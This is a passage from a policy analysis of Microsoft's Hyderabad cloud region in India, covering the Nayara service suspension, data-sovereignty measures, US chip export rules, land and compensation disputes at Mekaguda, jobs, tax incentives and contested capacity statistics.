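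The court did not decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend Nayara's services, so another Indian company in the same position would have no ruling to rely on. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) describes the case as ending in the refiner's favour, and Nayara did get its services back. Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* (2025) reported that the court left Nayara free to return to court.

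Nayara credited the court with getting its services restored. Microsoft, in a statement quoted in *Microsoft restores services*, mentioned talks with the European Union about keeping the service going. The timing suggests that the lawsuit at least made Microsoft act sooner. If so, Nayara had some leverage because Microsoft had an Indian subsidiary, which an Indian court can give orders to. Microsoft had that subsidiary long before it opened the Hyderabad region.

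The suspension probably did limited damage to India's fuel supply. Nayara cut output at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Nayara alleged "significant operational hardship" in court, but reported "no disruption to business continuity" after the services were restored. The episode is strong evidence that a foreign sanctions decision can lock an important Indian company out of its own files within days, but it gives little reason to think that this alone would stop a refinery.

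The national government kept working with Microsoft after the suspension. In December 2025, less than five months later, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised the company's $17.5 billion pledge as a sign of India's rise as "a reliable technology partner". The labour ministry was also adding Microsoft's AI services to its employment portal and to e-Shram, a platform for informal workers that runs on Azure and connects them to 18 welfare schemes. The two platforms are meant to serve more than 310 million people, so a suspension there could do far more harm than the one at Nayara. The tax holiday for foreign cloud companies further encourages reliance on them.

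### What would survive a cut-off

Customer-held keys don't help a company in Nayara's position, because they would stop Microsoft from reading its files but wouldn't let the company retrieve them from Microsoft's machines. Sovereign Private Cloud, which Microsoft announced for India in December 2025, comes closest to an answer. It runs in a customer's or partner's data centre and can operate without a connection to Microsoft. In February 2026 Microsoft extended the disconnected version to large AI models, according to LatestLY's *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud Enhances Governance and Productivity*.

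A refiner that ran its e-mail this way could keep using it after Microsoft closed its account, at least for a time. But without updates its software would slowly become less secure, and it would have no support from Microsoft when something broke. It would also have to buy or rent its own machines and pay for spare ones, costs that companies move to the cloud to avoid. The best protection Microsoft offers against a cut-off therefore requires running the most important systems outside the Hyderabad region.

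A contract can also help if it requires notice before a suspension and time to copy data out. But Nayara lost access, though it argued that its contract gave Microsoft no right to suspend service. A customer can enforce a contract in court, but a provider that fears a heavy penalty under sanctions law may prefer to break it and pay damages.

The table compares these measures.

| Measure | If a foreign government demands data | If Microsoft suspends service |
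|---|---|---|
| Compliance rules in Sovereign Public Cloud | can keep data in India, but do not block a US warrant | no help |
| Keys held outside Microsoft | protect stored files, but not records about the account | no help |
| Confidential computing | protects data in use, if the customer trusts the chip and software | no help |
| Promise to challenge orders | may delay, narrow or defeat an order | no help, unless it also covers suspensions |
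| Disconnected private cloud | leaves Microsoft with little to hand over | systems keep running, without updates or support |

A cheaper precaution is to keep a current copy of important data with a different provider, in a format that other software can read. This would not have kept Nayara's Microsoft programs running, but Nayara's staff could have opened their old files.

### Renting without learning to build

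Even if Microsoft never disclosed a customer's files or suspended a customer's service, India could pay for computing without learning how to provide it. Sen's *Building India's Data Centres*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold 87 percent of the Indian market for rented computing infrastructure. A country that rents nearly everything from three suppliers has little bargaining power when they raise prices or change their terms, and it trains fewer of the engineers who could set up a competitor.

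Domestic providers face several obstacles, beginning with cost. Sen puts the average cost of building a data centre in India at $7 per watt, or about $700 million for a 100 MW site. By Sen's rule of thumb, such a site could power about 71,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together would cost far more than the site. Large companies can charge less because they spread these costs over many customers. Customers also prefer a provider with a global network and many connected services, and leaving is expensive once they have built their systems around those services. India is also short of specialists in cooling, energy management and security.

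Sen considers weak demand an even more basic problem, since most Indian companies already use foreign clouds and have little reason to pay for an alternative. Public money has not solved this so far. Only 144 users had signed up by September 2025 for the government's online portal, which offers subsidised AI chips. Sen also worries that the portal's low prices will drive out the new companies that India wants to encourage. Just Security's article on US export controls and India, however, describes Indian firms in 2026 as "starving for compute access". Demand may have grown in the meantime, or firms may want computing that the portal does not provide, so the low number of users does not show that demand is weak across India.

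Sen does not recommend trying to match Microsoft, because a new Indian company is unlikely to compete in general-purpose cloud computing. It might succeed with small data centres near users or with specialised work. Sen would focus development on defence, finance and health, and limit direct government intervention to partnerships with private companies. Sen opposes broad rules that force all data to stay in India, because they would raise costs and hinder trade. This modest programme would leave most Indian companies on foreign clouds for years.

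The paper is less convincing when it treats data centres in India as a defence against another suspension like Nayara's. It cites that suspension as a reason to build more of them, but it also aims to attract foreign investors, whose data centres would count towards Indian capacity. Running a data centre in Hyderabad leaves Microsoft just as able to suspend a customer. Protection would have to come from a provider that foreign governments have less power over.

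An Indian-owned provider could still be exposed to foreign legal pressure. The US Justice Department says that US courts can have jurisdiction over foreign companies with sufficient ties to the United States. TCS does much of its business there, so it might receive the same kind of warrant as Microsoft. An Indian provider with many European customers would also have reason to hesitate to serve a company under EU sanctions. A provider that does nearly all its business in India would be the safest, but it would have fewer customers to share its costs.

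Microsoft replies that Indians learn a lot from its investment. Its employees in India help develop its AI products and operate its data centres, and some will take that experience to Indian companies. Microsoft also says it trained 5.6 million people in AI skills in 2025, towards a goal of 20 million by 2030. But training that many people in a year is more likely to teach them to use AI tools than to run a cloud.

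Indian companies are already learning to construct the buildings. AdaniConneX, a joint venture of Adani Group, built the one that Microsoft leases in Elikatta. The harder part is the software that divides thousands of machines among customers and keeps them running when parts fail. Working with Microsoft could teach an Indian company some of this. Puneet Chandok said in December 2025 that Microsoft was working with TCS on a sovereign cloud partnership, according to Mint's *Microsoft steps up AI game* (2025). Microsoft did not mention the partnership when it announced its $17.5 billion pledge a few days later. Even with such a partnership, TCS would be running Microsoft's software.

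### American chips in Indian data centres

An Indian provider that wrote all its own software would still have to import its AI chips, mostly from American companies, and US export rules limit what it can do with them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The US export control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule targets remote use of chips through data centres in third countries, which include India.

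Microsoft may therefore need a US licence to supply a large amount of AI computing in Hyderabad to the Indian arm of a Chinese phone maker, and an Indian-owned data centre with the same chips may need one too. Data centres also have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule should change little for most Indian customers. India is not among the five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) for which the US added licence requirements on chip sales because it feared the chips would be diverted.

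The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries by how freely they could buy advanced chips, put India in a restricted tier. The Trump administration dropped the rule, and BIS (2026) confirmed in May guidance that it was not enforcing the rule's licence requirements, except for companies based in China and other embargoed countries. Just Security reports that officials have since reviewed licences case by case without published criteria, and that some approvals now take months instead of weeks. Some Indian firms are responding with software that can run on older or non-American chips.

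Losing access to new chips would harm an Indian customer more slowly than losing a cloud account. Microsoft locked Nayara out within days, but an Indian provider that could no longer buy American chips could keep running the ones it had. It would fall behind over several years, which would give it time to look for other suppliers.

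## The objections over land, jobs and public money

Villagers, researchers and rights groups argue that farmers lost land for far less than it was worth, that the Hyderabad data centres offer their families little steady work, and that taxpayers are helping a company that doesn't need the help. These complaints would apply even if an Indian company owned the cloud region and made its own chips. Microsoft and the Telangana government reject some of the complaints outright and answer others by pointing to gains for the wider economy.

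### The court case at Mekaguda

The best-documented dispute is at Mekaguda, a dairy village on the outskirts of Hyderabad. Its farmers deliver more than 4,000 litres of milk a day to a state-run collection centre, according to the news outlet Rest of World. They need fodder, clean water and open tracks for their cattle. In March 2022 Microsoft bought about 22 acres there, and residents soon objected that the company was blocking cart tracks and encroaching on Tungakunta, a nearby lake.

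They complained to state officials in mid-2022, according to Land Conflict Watch. The revenue and irrigation departments and the state industrial corporation, which had supplied the land, upheld the acquisition because they considered the project to be for public use. Even if public use justifies giving Microsoft its 22 acres, it can't justify a fence outside them.

In July 2023, 56 residents (57 by Land Conflict Watch's count) filed a writ petition in the Telangana High Court against Microsoft and 35 other companies and government bodies. The petition, WP(PIL) 49/2023, asks the court to make public bodies carry out their legal duties, and is a public interest litigation, which lets the residents sue on behalf of a wider community. The residents allege that Microsoft fenced off about 380 metres of a cart track outside its plot and left waste in the lake, on the road and in underground wells.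 They also allege that industry in the area has polluted the groundwater of five villages, affecting 20,000 people.

Microsoft asked the court in September 2023 to dismiss the petition. It denied occupying land illegally or polluting the lake, arguing that IT companies do not dump industrial waste and that it had no plans to manufacture anything on the site. It also accused the elected village head, Chinthalapally Pandu Ranga Reddy, of exploiting the position for personal gain, which Reddy denies.

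On 2 May 2024 a judge refused to order Microsoft to "stop the illegal activities" while the case was pending, and called the request "vague". Neither this refusal of interim relief nor the court's decision to admit the petition settled whether the residents are right. Land Conflict Watch listed the case as pending on 10 September 2025. It was probably still open in 2026, when a Microsoft spokesperson told Rest of World that the company would continue to deal with the matter "through the appropriate legal process". The delay favours Microsoft, because the village head wants the building demolished and a court is less likely to order that once customers depend on it.

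The state government has taken Microsoft's side. Jayesh Ranjan, then its top IT official, said in 2024 that Microsoft had every permission it needed and that irrigation officers regularly visited the site to check its boundaries. He called Microsoft "a global company with very high compliance standards". The officers' visits are better evidence of compliance than the company's reputation, but Ranjan gave no measurements. The state also wanted the building finished, and when Microsoft reported problems with the village council in July 2024, the IT minister told the local administrator to resolve them "by evening".

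The encroachment claim is plausible but unproven. Reporters from Rest of World who visited in July 2024 saw barbed wire beyond Microsoft's boundary wall, with a "private property" sign between the two, but could not establish who had put up the fence. A surveyor could settle the claim by comparing the fence with the boundaries in the land records. If the track is 3 metres wide, 380 metres of it covers a little over a quarter of an acre, or about 1 percent of Microsoft's plot, but losing it could still cut farmers off from much larger fields.

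The evidence that Microsoft polluted the lake is weaker. The reporters saw pipes running from the wall into piles of mud but could not find out what the pipes were for. Mekaguda also has older factories, including one run by the drugmaker Natco. The Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Citizen Jury* (2026), a presentation of research in the village, describes residents' worries about the lake but concludes that the data centre's part in any pollution "remains unclear". Microsoft's reply is also incomplete, because mud and wet cement can wash into a lake from a building site even if nothing is manufactured there.

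In its environmental assessment, Microsoft reported no significantly large bodies of water within 15 km, only "many small seasonal lakes/ponds". Jasveen Jairath, who founded the campaign Save Our Urban Lakes, argues that seasonal lakes belong to one connected system and that building over them has caused floods around Hyderabad. Jairath says that under state law even these lakes have fixed boundaries that builders must respect, so Tungakunta's size would not excuse Microsoft if it did build on the lake.

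### How farmland becomes industrial land

Governments in India can take land without the owner's consent if they need it for a "public purpose", such as defence, infrastructure or urban development, and pay compensation. A private company can own what is built, because the test is whether the project benefits the public. The state and national governments argue that data centres meet this test by bringing development and jobs.

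A 2013 national law limits this power. BehanBox's *‘Distributing Land Like Candy’* explains that the government must study how a project would affect local people and get the consent of 70 to 80 percent of the affected families. It must also pay up to four times the market value in rural areas, or twice in cities, and help displaced people resettle.

Companies can avoid these rules by acquiring land through state industrial corporations. In Telangana, the corporation identifies suitable land, adds it to a stock of industrial plots, speeds up the permits and transfers the title to a company. The company deals with a state agency and never has to negotiate with the families who farmed there. According to BehanBox, the transfer escapes the 2013 law's checks because the state already holds the land. Researchers told BehanBox they knew of no documented social impact study for any planned or unfinished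 data centre in India.

Land Conflict Watch reports that the Telangana corporation "pooled and transferred" the land at Mekaguda. In some Indian schemes, pooling means owners give up farmland and get back a smaller plot with roads and services. Neighbouring Andhra Pradesh did this for its planned capital at Amaravati, where tenant farmers without formal title received nothing. The word may mean only that the corporation combined several parcels at Mekaguda, since Land Conflict Watch doesn't mention any exchange of plots. It also doesn't give the price the original owners received or say whether they had a choice.

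Telangana classes data centres as essential services, which helps keep them running through strikes and power shortages but does not in itself allow the state to take anyone's land. BehanBox treats "essential service" and "public purpose" as similar labels, although they have different effects.

### What villagers told researchers

The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a nonprofit in New Delhi, began studying Microsoft's and Amazon's data centres in Telangana in August 2025. Its researchers worked in Mekaguda and in Begarikancha, a village next to an Amazon site. They held six group discussions with farmers, village council members and community health workers, and interviewed ten other people, including lawyers, water experts, activists and data centre workers. The study, by Kanjilal, Singh and Dangwal, appeared in *Just AI, Just Land*. The Association for Progressive Communications supported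 it, and the AI + Planetary Justice Alliance was one of its partners.

The researchers were critical of data centres, but they also reported findings that weaken the case against them. Residents described no increase in power cuts. The foundation found that Mekaguda had no immediate water shortage because a state programme pipes in water daily, although some residents complained about its quality. The study had no random sample or similar village for comparison, so it can't show how common a grievance is or how much of it the data centres caused. It is much better evidence of what people experienced and who had a say.

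Elected village heads and council members told the researchers that officials had hardly consulted them. BehanBox reported that women in the area did not distinguish the data centres from chemical plants, which suggests that few people had explained the projects to them. Microsoft has been more accommodating in Michigan, where it paused plans for a data centre in January 2026 to talk to residents. American landowners can often turn down an offer, so companies there have more reason to negotiate.

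Microsoft works with the charity United Way of Hyderabad to set up village development committees. Its October 2025 fact sheet lists a water project in Elikatta and the renovation of a women's common space in Chandanvelly, but nothing in Mekaguda. These projects may be useful, but a committee formed after the state has assigned the land cannot influence where a data centre goes.

The most serious charge is that farmers were paid far less than their land was worth. One farmer quoted by Kanjilal, Singh and Dangwal (2026) received Rs 7.7 lakh (770,000 rupees) for land that the government then passed on for more than Rs 1 crore, about 13 times as much. A district official of the Communist Party of India (Marxist) gave a similar figure of Rs 7.9 lakh for an acre with a market price of Rs 1 crore. The Rs 1 crore figure is realistic, since Microsoft paid Rs 72 crore for its 52 acres at Chandanvelly,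 or nearly Rs 1.4 crore an acre.

Neither speaker said that the land went to Microsoft. BehanBox places the claim in Mekaguda, but attributes it to the party. Land prices near Amazon's site reportedly rose five- or sixfold in two years, so if the state bought the farmer's land long before selling it, rising prices could explain part of the gap. If the two sales were close together, officials either ignored the compensation formula or started from a market value that was far too low. In both cases the state bears more responsibility than the company that bought the land, because the state set the farmer's payment and then sold the land.

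Some families were in a weak position because they held assigned land, which the government had given to landless people on condition that they not sell it. Many of these families belong to Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official terms for groups that have long faced severe discrimination. Because they cannot sell the land, they have no market price to cite when the state takes it back, and the foundation reports that the state has paid them well below market value. People who have farmed for decades without papers may get nothing.

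### Jobs before and after the opening

Microsoft's strongest answer to the objection over jobs is construction work, though most of these jobs end when the buildings are finished. In its fact sheet, Microsoft expected the three data centres then being built around Hyderabad to take about 22.4 million hours of work and employ more than 5,490 people at the peak. At 48 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, that would occupy the peak workforce for about 20 months.

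Permanent jobs are far fewer. Microsoft puts the figure at about 50 employees per building, working in shifts around the clock. A plan for Mekaguda by Microsoft's consultant AECOM gives 180, which may include guards, cleaners and other contractors, or cover more than one building. According to The Siasat Daily's *Activists raise alarm over ‘Google-Adani’ data center in AP*, Google's two data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, together employ 400 people, so 180 for one site is believable.

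If each of the three data centres is a single building with 50 to 180 employees, together they provide 150 to 540 permanent jobs. In 2022, when Microsoft planned three data centres, the state put the investment at Rs 15,000 crore. That is Rs 100 crore (about $13 million) per permanent job on the lower estimate and Rs 28 crore (about $3.7 million) on the higher one. On the lower estimate, construction provides about three times as much work as the first 20 years of operation.

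But capital per job is a poor measure of what a village gains or loses, because Mekaguda was never going to receive Rs 15,000 crore to spend on something else. The village gave up 22 acres of land, enough for about eight farms of average Indian size, so a data centre with 180 workers very probably employs more people than the fields did. The objection is stronger when it concerns who gets the jobs. A dairy farmer can't easily become an electrical engineer, and even qualified residents may not find suitable work. Kanjilal and colleagues describe a trained engineer who works as a guard at a data centre and is fighting in court for better compensation for land the state acquired.

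The national effect on employment is small too. The credit rating agency Moody's Ratings expects data centre construction to account for about 0.01 percent of India's industrial employment in 2025, and finished data centres for 0.02 percent, according to IANS's *Data centre boom to add 0.13 pc to India's GDP* (2026). The Indian government has projected nearly 100,000 engineering jobs by 2030. Companies that use the data centres' computing may create many more jobs than the centres do, but those jobs could be in Bengaluru or Mumbai as easily as in the villages around Hyderabad.

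### The tax holiday

The national government announced its tax holiday for foreign cloud companies on 1 February 2026. The holiday runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2047, according to the amendment reproduced by TaxGuru. That is 21 tax years, though most reports call it a 20-year holiday. The government's Press Information Bureau says the long period is meant to give global cloud providers certainty while countries compete for data centres.

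To qualify for the tax exemption, a foreign company must buy its computing from a data centre that an Indian company owns and operates, and make any sales to Indian users through an Indian reseller, according to Taxmann's *[Analysis] Finance Bill 2026* (2026). Legal 500 describes the exemption as covering only foreign companies that the government has officially notified. It applies to income from customers overseas and excludes services to Indian users, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*.

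Microsoft can probably meet these conditions through a subsidiary. Indian tax law generally treats a company registered in India as Indian even if a foreign parent owns all of it. The finance ministry also set terms for a data centre company that is "a related entity" of the cloud provider, in a release reproduced by TaxGuru (2026). Tax officials will accept a profit of 15 percent on such a company's costs. This "safe harbour" protects the company from disputes over whether it should have charged its parent more.

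Suppose a bank in Kenya pays Microsoft's American parent Rs 200 for computing that costs an Indian subsidiary Rs 100 to provide. The parent pays the subsidiary Rs 115. At a corporate tax rate of about 25 percent, India collects just under Rs 4 on the subsidiary's profit of Rs 15. The parent has Rs 85 left for software, sales and other costs, and India doesn't tax whatever profit remains.

| Who earns the income | Customer abroad | Customer in India |
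|---|---|---|
| Qualifying foreign cloud company | exempt until 31 March 2047 | outside the exemption; must sell through an Indian reseller |
| Indian company that runs the data centre for it | pays tax on its profit | pays tax on its profit |
| Indian-owned cloud provider | pays tax on its profit | pays tax on its profit |

How much the tax holiday costs taxpayers depends on what Microsoft would have done without it. If Microsoft would have served the Kenyan bank from the United Arab Emirates, India gains almost Rs 4. If it would have used Hyderabad anyway, India loses the tax on whatever share of the parent's profit it could have taxed under the ordinary rules. The best argument for the holiday is that foreign cloud companies might otherwise have avoided India because using servers there could expose them to Indian tax on their profits.

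That argument does not apply to the decision to build in Hyderabad, because Microsoft had scheduled the region's mid-2026 opening two months before the government announced the tax holiday. The holiday may still affect how much foreign business Microsoft sends there. Microsoft plans to use Hyderabad as a hub for Asia and the Global South, and the holiday rewards that kind of business. An Indian-owned cloud provider that sold the same service to the Kenyan bank would pay tax on its full profit, which is hard to reconcile with the government's wish for more Indian control of computing.

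### What Telangana provides

Telangana has its own incentive policy for data centres. The Digital Empowerment Foundation lists rebates of up to 50 percent on building fees, cheaper land and electricity, generator fuel below the market price and connections to two power grids. The policy also exempts data centres from statutory power cuts and lets them certify their own compliance with key labour laws instead of facing inspections. According to the foundation, it exempts all but large IT parks from the state's pollution control act. Microsoft still went through an environmental clearance for Mekaguda.

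These are the terms offered to the industry, and there appears to be no public figure for what Microsoft has received. It may have used only some of the incentives. The state has also built infrastructure that helps the company. Data Center Dynamics, drawing on Rest of World's reporting, listed electricity substations, flood-water canals and a new 220-kilovolt power line. Taxpayers may lose little if Microsoft pays for these through its connection charges and electricity bills, but otherwise other customers or the state budget will cover the difference. Telangana could resolve much of this argument by disclosing the costs and who is paying them.

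State support for data centres can be large. In Andhra Pradesh, Google is to receive incentives worth Rs 22,002 crore ($2.4 billion) over 20 years for a $15 billion project, according to the Human Rights Forum, an activist group. That is 16 percent of the planned investment and more than the entire Rs 15,000 crore planned for Microsoft's region in 2022. Each state negotiates its own terms, so Microsoft's incentives cannot be inferred from Google's.

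### The claim of 3.5 rupees for every rupee

Puneet Chandok answers doubts about the economic benefit by saying that a data centre produces 3.5 rupees of "impact" for each rupee invested. The figure comes from a Boston Consulting Group study, which estimates that data centre construction could generate $140 billion to $200 billion in economic output for India through 2030, according to Business Standard.

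Such figures usually come from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. *Powering the digital future* (Meyer, Rival and colleagues, 2025), a similar BCG study of Malaysia, explains the firm's method. BCG starts with what data centre companies spend locally on construction and operations, then adds the resulting sales for suppliers, such as cement makers, and for the suppliers' own suppliers. The total is 2.6 times the original spending. BCG separately counts the extra spending that employees do with their wages. Including it raises the Malaysian multiplier to about 3.5, so the Indian figure may include it too.

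The multiplier probably doesn't apply to all the money invested. Dividing BCG's Indian output estimate by 3.5 gives spending of $40 billion to $57 billion, roughly half of the more than $100 billion in commitments BCG cites. Companies may spend the rest after 2030, or BCG may have left out imported equipment. For Malaysia, BCG used construction costs of $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, which is close to the cost of an Indian site excluding AI chips.

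Leaving out the chips greatly reduces the estimate of Indian output. TCS plans a $110 billion AI campus near Hyderabad, of which $88 billion, or 80 percent, is for IT equipment, according to ssmb.in (2026). If all the equipment came from abroad and the multiplier applied only to the other 20 percent, each rupee invested would generate 0.7 rupees of Indian output instead of 3.5. An ordinary cloud region has fewer AI chips, so its figure would fall between the two.

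Output is also larger than income. If a builder uses Rs 40 of steel from a steelmaker in a wall worth Rs 100, total output is Rs 140, because the steel is counted twice. Gross domestic product (GDP) avoids this by counting only the value each business adds.

A multiplier also leaves out what the same workers, land and electricity would have produced elsewhere. A hospital or a railway would have a multiplier too, so the 3.5 figure cannot show that a data centre deserves public money more than they do. The figure doesn't subtract tax breaks or the losses of farmers who received too little for their land, but it also omits what customers gain from better computing, which could be the region's largest benefit.

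Business Standard did not report who paid for the Indian study. The Malaysian study opens with profiles of BCG and DayOne, which runs data centres in Malaysia. This suggests that DayOne was a partner or sponsor. A sponsor's interest could explain a preference for total output over GDP, but it would not make the arithmetic wrong.

Moody's measured the contribution to GDP and reached a much smaller figure. It expects data centres to contribute about 0.13 percent by 2030, which would be about $8 billion a year in a $6 trillion economy. BCG's total would be $28 billion to $40 billion a year if spread over five years. Moody's considers the investment important for particular places but "not yet large enough to materially change the national growth profile". It expects the long-term gain to depend on whether equipment suppliers set up in India, more Indian companies adopt cloud services and the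 country exports more digital services.

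## Whether India has a fifth of the world's data and 3 percent of its data centres

India probably has less computing than its economy could use, but the shortfall is far smaller than one common comparison suggests. Puneet Chandok begins his case for more data centres by saying that India creates about 20 percent of the world's data but has only 3 percent of its data centre capacity. Officials, consultants and journalists repeat these figures, which seem to imply that India needs about seven times the computing it has. No published measurement supports the 20 percent figure, and India's share of capacity is closer to 2 percent than 3.

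### Where the 20 percent comes from

The most official version of the claim is in the Economic Survey (2026), the finance ministry's yearly review of the economy. The ministry credits both figures to Nasscom, the trade association of India's IT industry, without naming a report. In *Economic Survey 2025-26*, a news story from the day of the Survey's release, Kannan mentions "a Nasscom report" but doesn't name it either.

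The oldest version traceable to Nasscom is *The Indian Data Center Opportunity* (2024), a post on its community website. The post, written by a deputy manager, lists all its sources in one line as "ET, CBRE, Moody, STTGDC Website". These are presumably the Economic Times, a property firm, a rating agency and a data centre operator, and nothing shows which of them supplied the 20 percent figure. Nasscom adds a disclaimer that posts by third parties do not reflect its own opinions. The ministry must also have had another source, because the post doesn't include the Survey's count of data centres.

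Later publications cite the ministry or the press. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) takes its "one fifth" from the ministry's press release about the Survey. Deloitte's *Attracting AI Data Centre Infrastructure Investment in India* (2025) cites an article in Fortune India.

Publications also differ on what the 20 percent measures. Deloitte describes India as "hosting" 20 percent of the world's data, which would mean that India had no shortage of storage. Elsewhere in its report, KPMG gives 20 percent as India's share of internet traffic, with no source. Agarwal (2026), in *India's data centre boom still in its early stages*, describes it as a share of data consumption. Creating, storing, sending and using data are different activities, and India is very unlikely to have a fifth of each. None of these publications gives a measurement or a method, so the 20 percent is best treated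 as a guess.

### People and internet traffic

The guess that India creates 20 percent of the world's data would be right if the average Indian created about 15 percent more than the average person elsewhere, since India has about 18 percent of the world's people. That is believable for mobile data, because Indian data plans are very cheap (about 8 rupees per gigabyte, according to the Survey) and many people have no other internet connection. It is harder to believe for all data, because rich countries have far more home broadband, office computers and automated factories per person.

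Traffic on Indian networks can be estimated from the Survey's figures of 1.018 billion internet subscriptions in September 2025 and average use of about 25 GB a month.

1.018 billion × 25 GB × 12 months ≈ 305 billion GB a year.

KPMG gives a higher average of 31 GB a month, which would raise the total to about 380 billion GB.

IDC, the market research company that Microsoft quotes on cloud spending, forecast that the world's data would reach 175 trillion GB by 2025, according to a submission to the telecoms regulator by STT Global Data Centres India (2022). A fifth of that is 35 trillion GB, roughly 100 times the traffic on India's networks. The two totals measure different things, because IDC's includes data that never crosses a network, such as security footage that a shop deletes after a week. Anyone who credits India with 20 percent of the world's data therefore has to estimate about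 99 percent of India's share without traffic records.

Traffic is a poor measure of how much data a country creates. When a million people stream a cricket match, the networks carry a million copies of video that one broadcaster made.

### The 3 percent

The ministry supports the 3 percent figure with a count of about 150 data centres in India out of 11,000 worldwide, but that is 1.4 percent.

The higher share may come from a different list of data centres. A chart in the Economic Survey's chapter on AI, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, uses World Bank data and gives India 3 percent of the world's data centres by number. Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026) takes its figure of about 271 Indian data centres from an online directory. The count depends on the smallest size of server room that the compilers include.

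Even an accurate count of data centres would be a poor measure of a country's computing capacity. For example, Britain had more data centres than China in a 2021 count cited by the Press Information Bureau (PIB).

Chandok used the word "capacity", which in this industry normally means power. The table compares the main estimates of both kinds.

| Estimate | India | World | India's share | What it counts |
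|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Survey, citing Nasscom | 150 | 11,000 | 1.4% | buildings |
| Economic Survey, citing the World Bank | not given | not given | 3% | buildings, June 2025 |
| ICRA | about 1.3 GW (implied) | 42 GW | about 3% | installed power, March 2025 |
| KPMG | 1.9 GW | 90 to 100 GW | 1.9 to 2.1% | installed power, year to March 2026 |
| Sen | 1.2 GW | 114 GW | 1.1% | power, April 2025 |

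Estimates of India's data-centre power differ mostly because the country is building quickly. The disagreement over its share comes mainly from the world totals, the largest of which is nearly three times the smallest. The smallest is in *Data Centres* (2025), by the Indian credit rating agency ICRA. ICRA's forecast for India covers only third-party data centres, whose owners rent space to other companies. If its world total is limited in the same way, it leaves out most of what Google, Meta and others build for themselves, and the 3 percent is India's share of rentable space.

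Sen probably understates India's share. Sen defines capacity as all the power a site needs, including cooling, but the 1.2 GW for India may be IT load alone, which is what property firms usually count. Sen assumes that an Indian site draws 1.6 watts for every watt its computers use, so 1.2 GW of IT load would need about 1.9 GW in total, and India's share would be 1.7 percent.

Electricity use is a separate check, with the advantage of counting only machines that are switched on. Systemiq puts data centres at about 0.5 percent of India's electricity consumption in 2024, which would be about 8.5 billion kilowatt-hours. *India Data Centre Market Update 2025* (2025), from the property consultancy Knight Frank, gives 384 billion kilowatt-hours for all the world's data centres in 2024. India's share is therefore about 2.2 percent. This estimate is rough because the 0.5 percent is rounded, but it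 agrees well with KPMG's figure.

The best estimate of India's share of the world's data centre capacity is therefore about 2 percent. Chandok's own figure of 2 GW for India is 2.0 to 2.2 percent of KPMG's world total, and it would be 3 percent only if the world total were about 67 GW.

The figure of 2 GW in September 2026 is credible because it fits the trend in earlier counts, though these do not all cover the same buildings. Business Today's *Economic Survey flags power, water, GPU bottlenecks* (2026) reports 1.28 GW in June 2025, while the services chapter of the Survey gives 1.4 GW for about the same time. Knight Frank counts 1.6 GW of IT load in seven large cities at the end of 2025, and KPMG gives 1.9 GW by March 2026.

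### Why data is a poor guide to computing

Even an accurate figure for data created would not be enough to work out how many data centres India needs. People and machines discard most data soon after creating it, and much of the rest stays on phones, laptops and office computers. A family's photographs, for example, are stored in a data centre only if the family backs them up online.

The data that does reach a data centre may need very little power. A petabyte of records fits on fifty 20-terabyte hard drives, which together draw around 400 watts. One Nvidia H100, a common accelerator (a chip built for AI calculations), draws up to 700 watts by Sen's figure. A company with a large archive it rarely opens may therefore need less electricity than a start-up that runs one accelerator all day.

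Demand for AI computing depends on how much people use AI and what they or their employers will pay for it. India's low spending may explain much of its low capacity. Chandok sees unmet demand in the gap between India's 20 percent share of the world's data and its 3 percent share of data centres. Sen, who puts India's share of capacity at only about 1 percent, attributes the gap to weak demand. The gap is consistent with both views.

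### Better measures of a shortage

The size of India's economy is a more sensible yardstick than its share of data, since companies and households pay for computing out of their incomes. India produces about 3.5 percent of world output at market exchange rates. The same share of KPMG's world total for data-centre capacity would be 3.2 to 3.5 GW, or 1.2 to 1.5 GW more than India has. If India's share of capacity had to match its 20 percent share of data, the shortfall would be 16 to 18 GW.

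This yardstick has its own weakness, because countries do not need to host computing in proportion to their output. The United States runs data centres for customers worldwide, and Indian firms can rent computing abroad. India might also want more than its share, given the size of its IT industry. But the calculation at least gives a shortfall that India could close in a few years.

India looks much worse on capacity per person. Agarwal reports that Sunil Gupta, who runs the Indian data centre company Yotta, puts the US at 17 GW for 350 million people, or about 49 watts each, and India at 1.4 GW for 1.4 billion, or 1 watt each. But average income in the US is about 30 times India's at market exchange rates, so one would expect most of this fiftyfold difference.

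Measures of spending on AI are patchier. Deloitte puts private AI investment in 2024 at $1.2 billion in India and $109.1 billion in the United States, but this money went to AI companies, which can rent computers anywhere. In one of its models, the finance ministry assumes a "realistic" Indian share of 4 percent of world demand for AI chips, which is much closer to India's share of world output than to 20 percent.

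If India is short of data centres, the existing ones should be nearly full. Those in Mumbai are, with an average vacancy rate of 6.7 percent in 2025, according to Knight Frank. But the rate was about 17 percent in Chennai and averaged 23 percent in Hyderabad, where Microsoft opened its region the following year. Knight Frank attributes Hyderabad's vacancies to developers building ahead of expected AI demand. The vacancy rates cover only space for rent, so they do not show how busy Amazon's own halls in Hyderabad are or how quickly Microsoft will fill its new ones.

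Leasing in 2025 gives Chandok more support. Tenants across India signed for 447 MW that year, while developers opened about 372 MW. AI accounted for 78 percent of the capacity leased, up from 23 percent the year before, and most of those deals were in Mumbai. This demand weakens Sen's argument, which dates from October 2025. It is good evidence that India's need for AI computing is growing, but weaker evidence that Hyderabad was short of it.

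### The claim that 90 to 95 percent of Indian data is abroad

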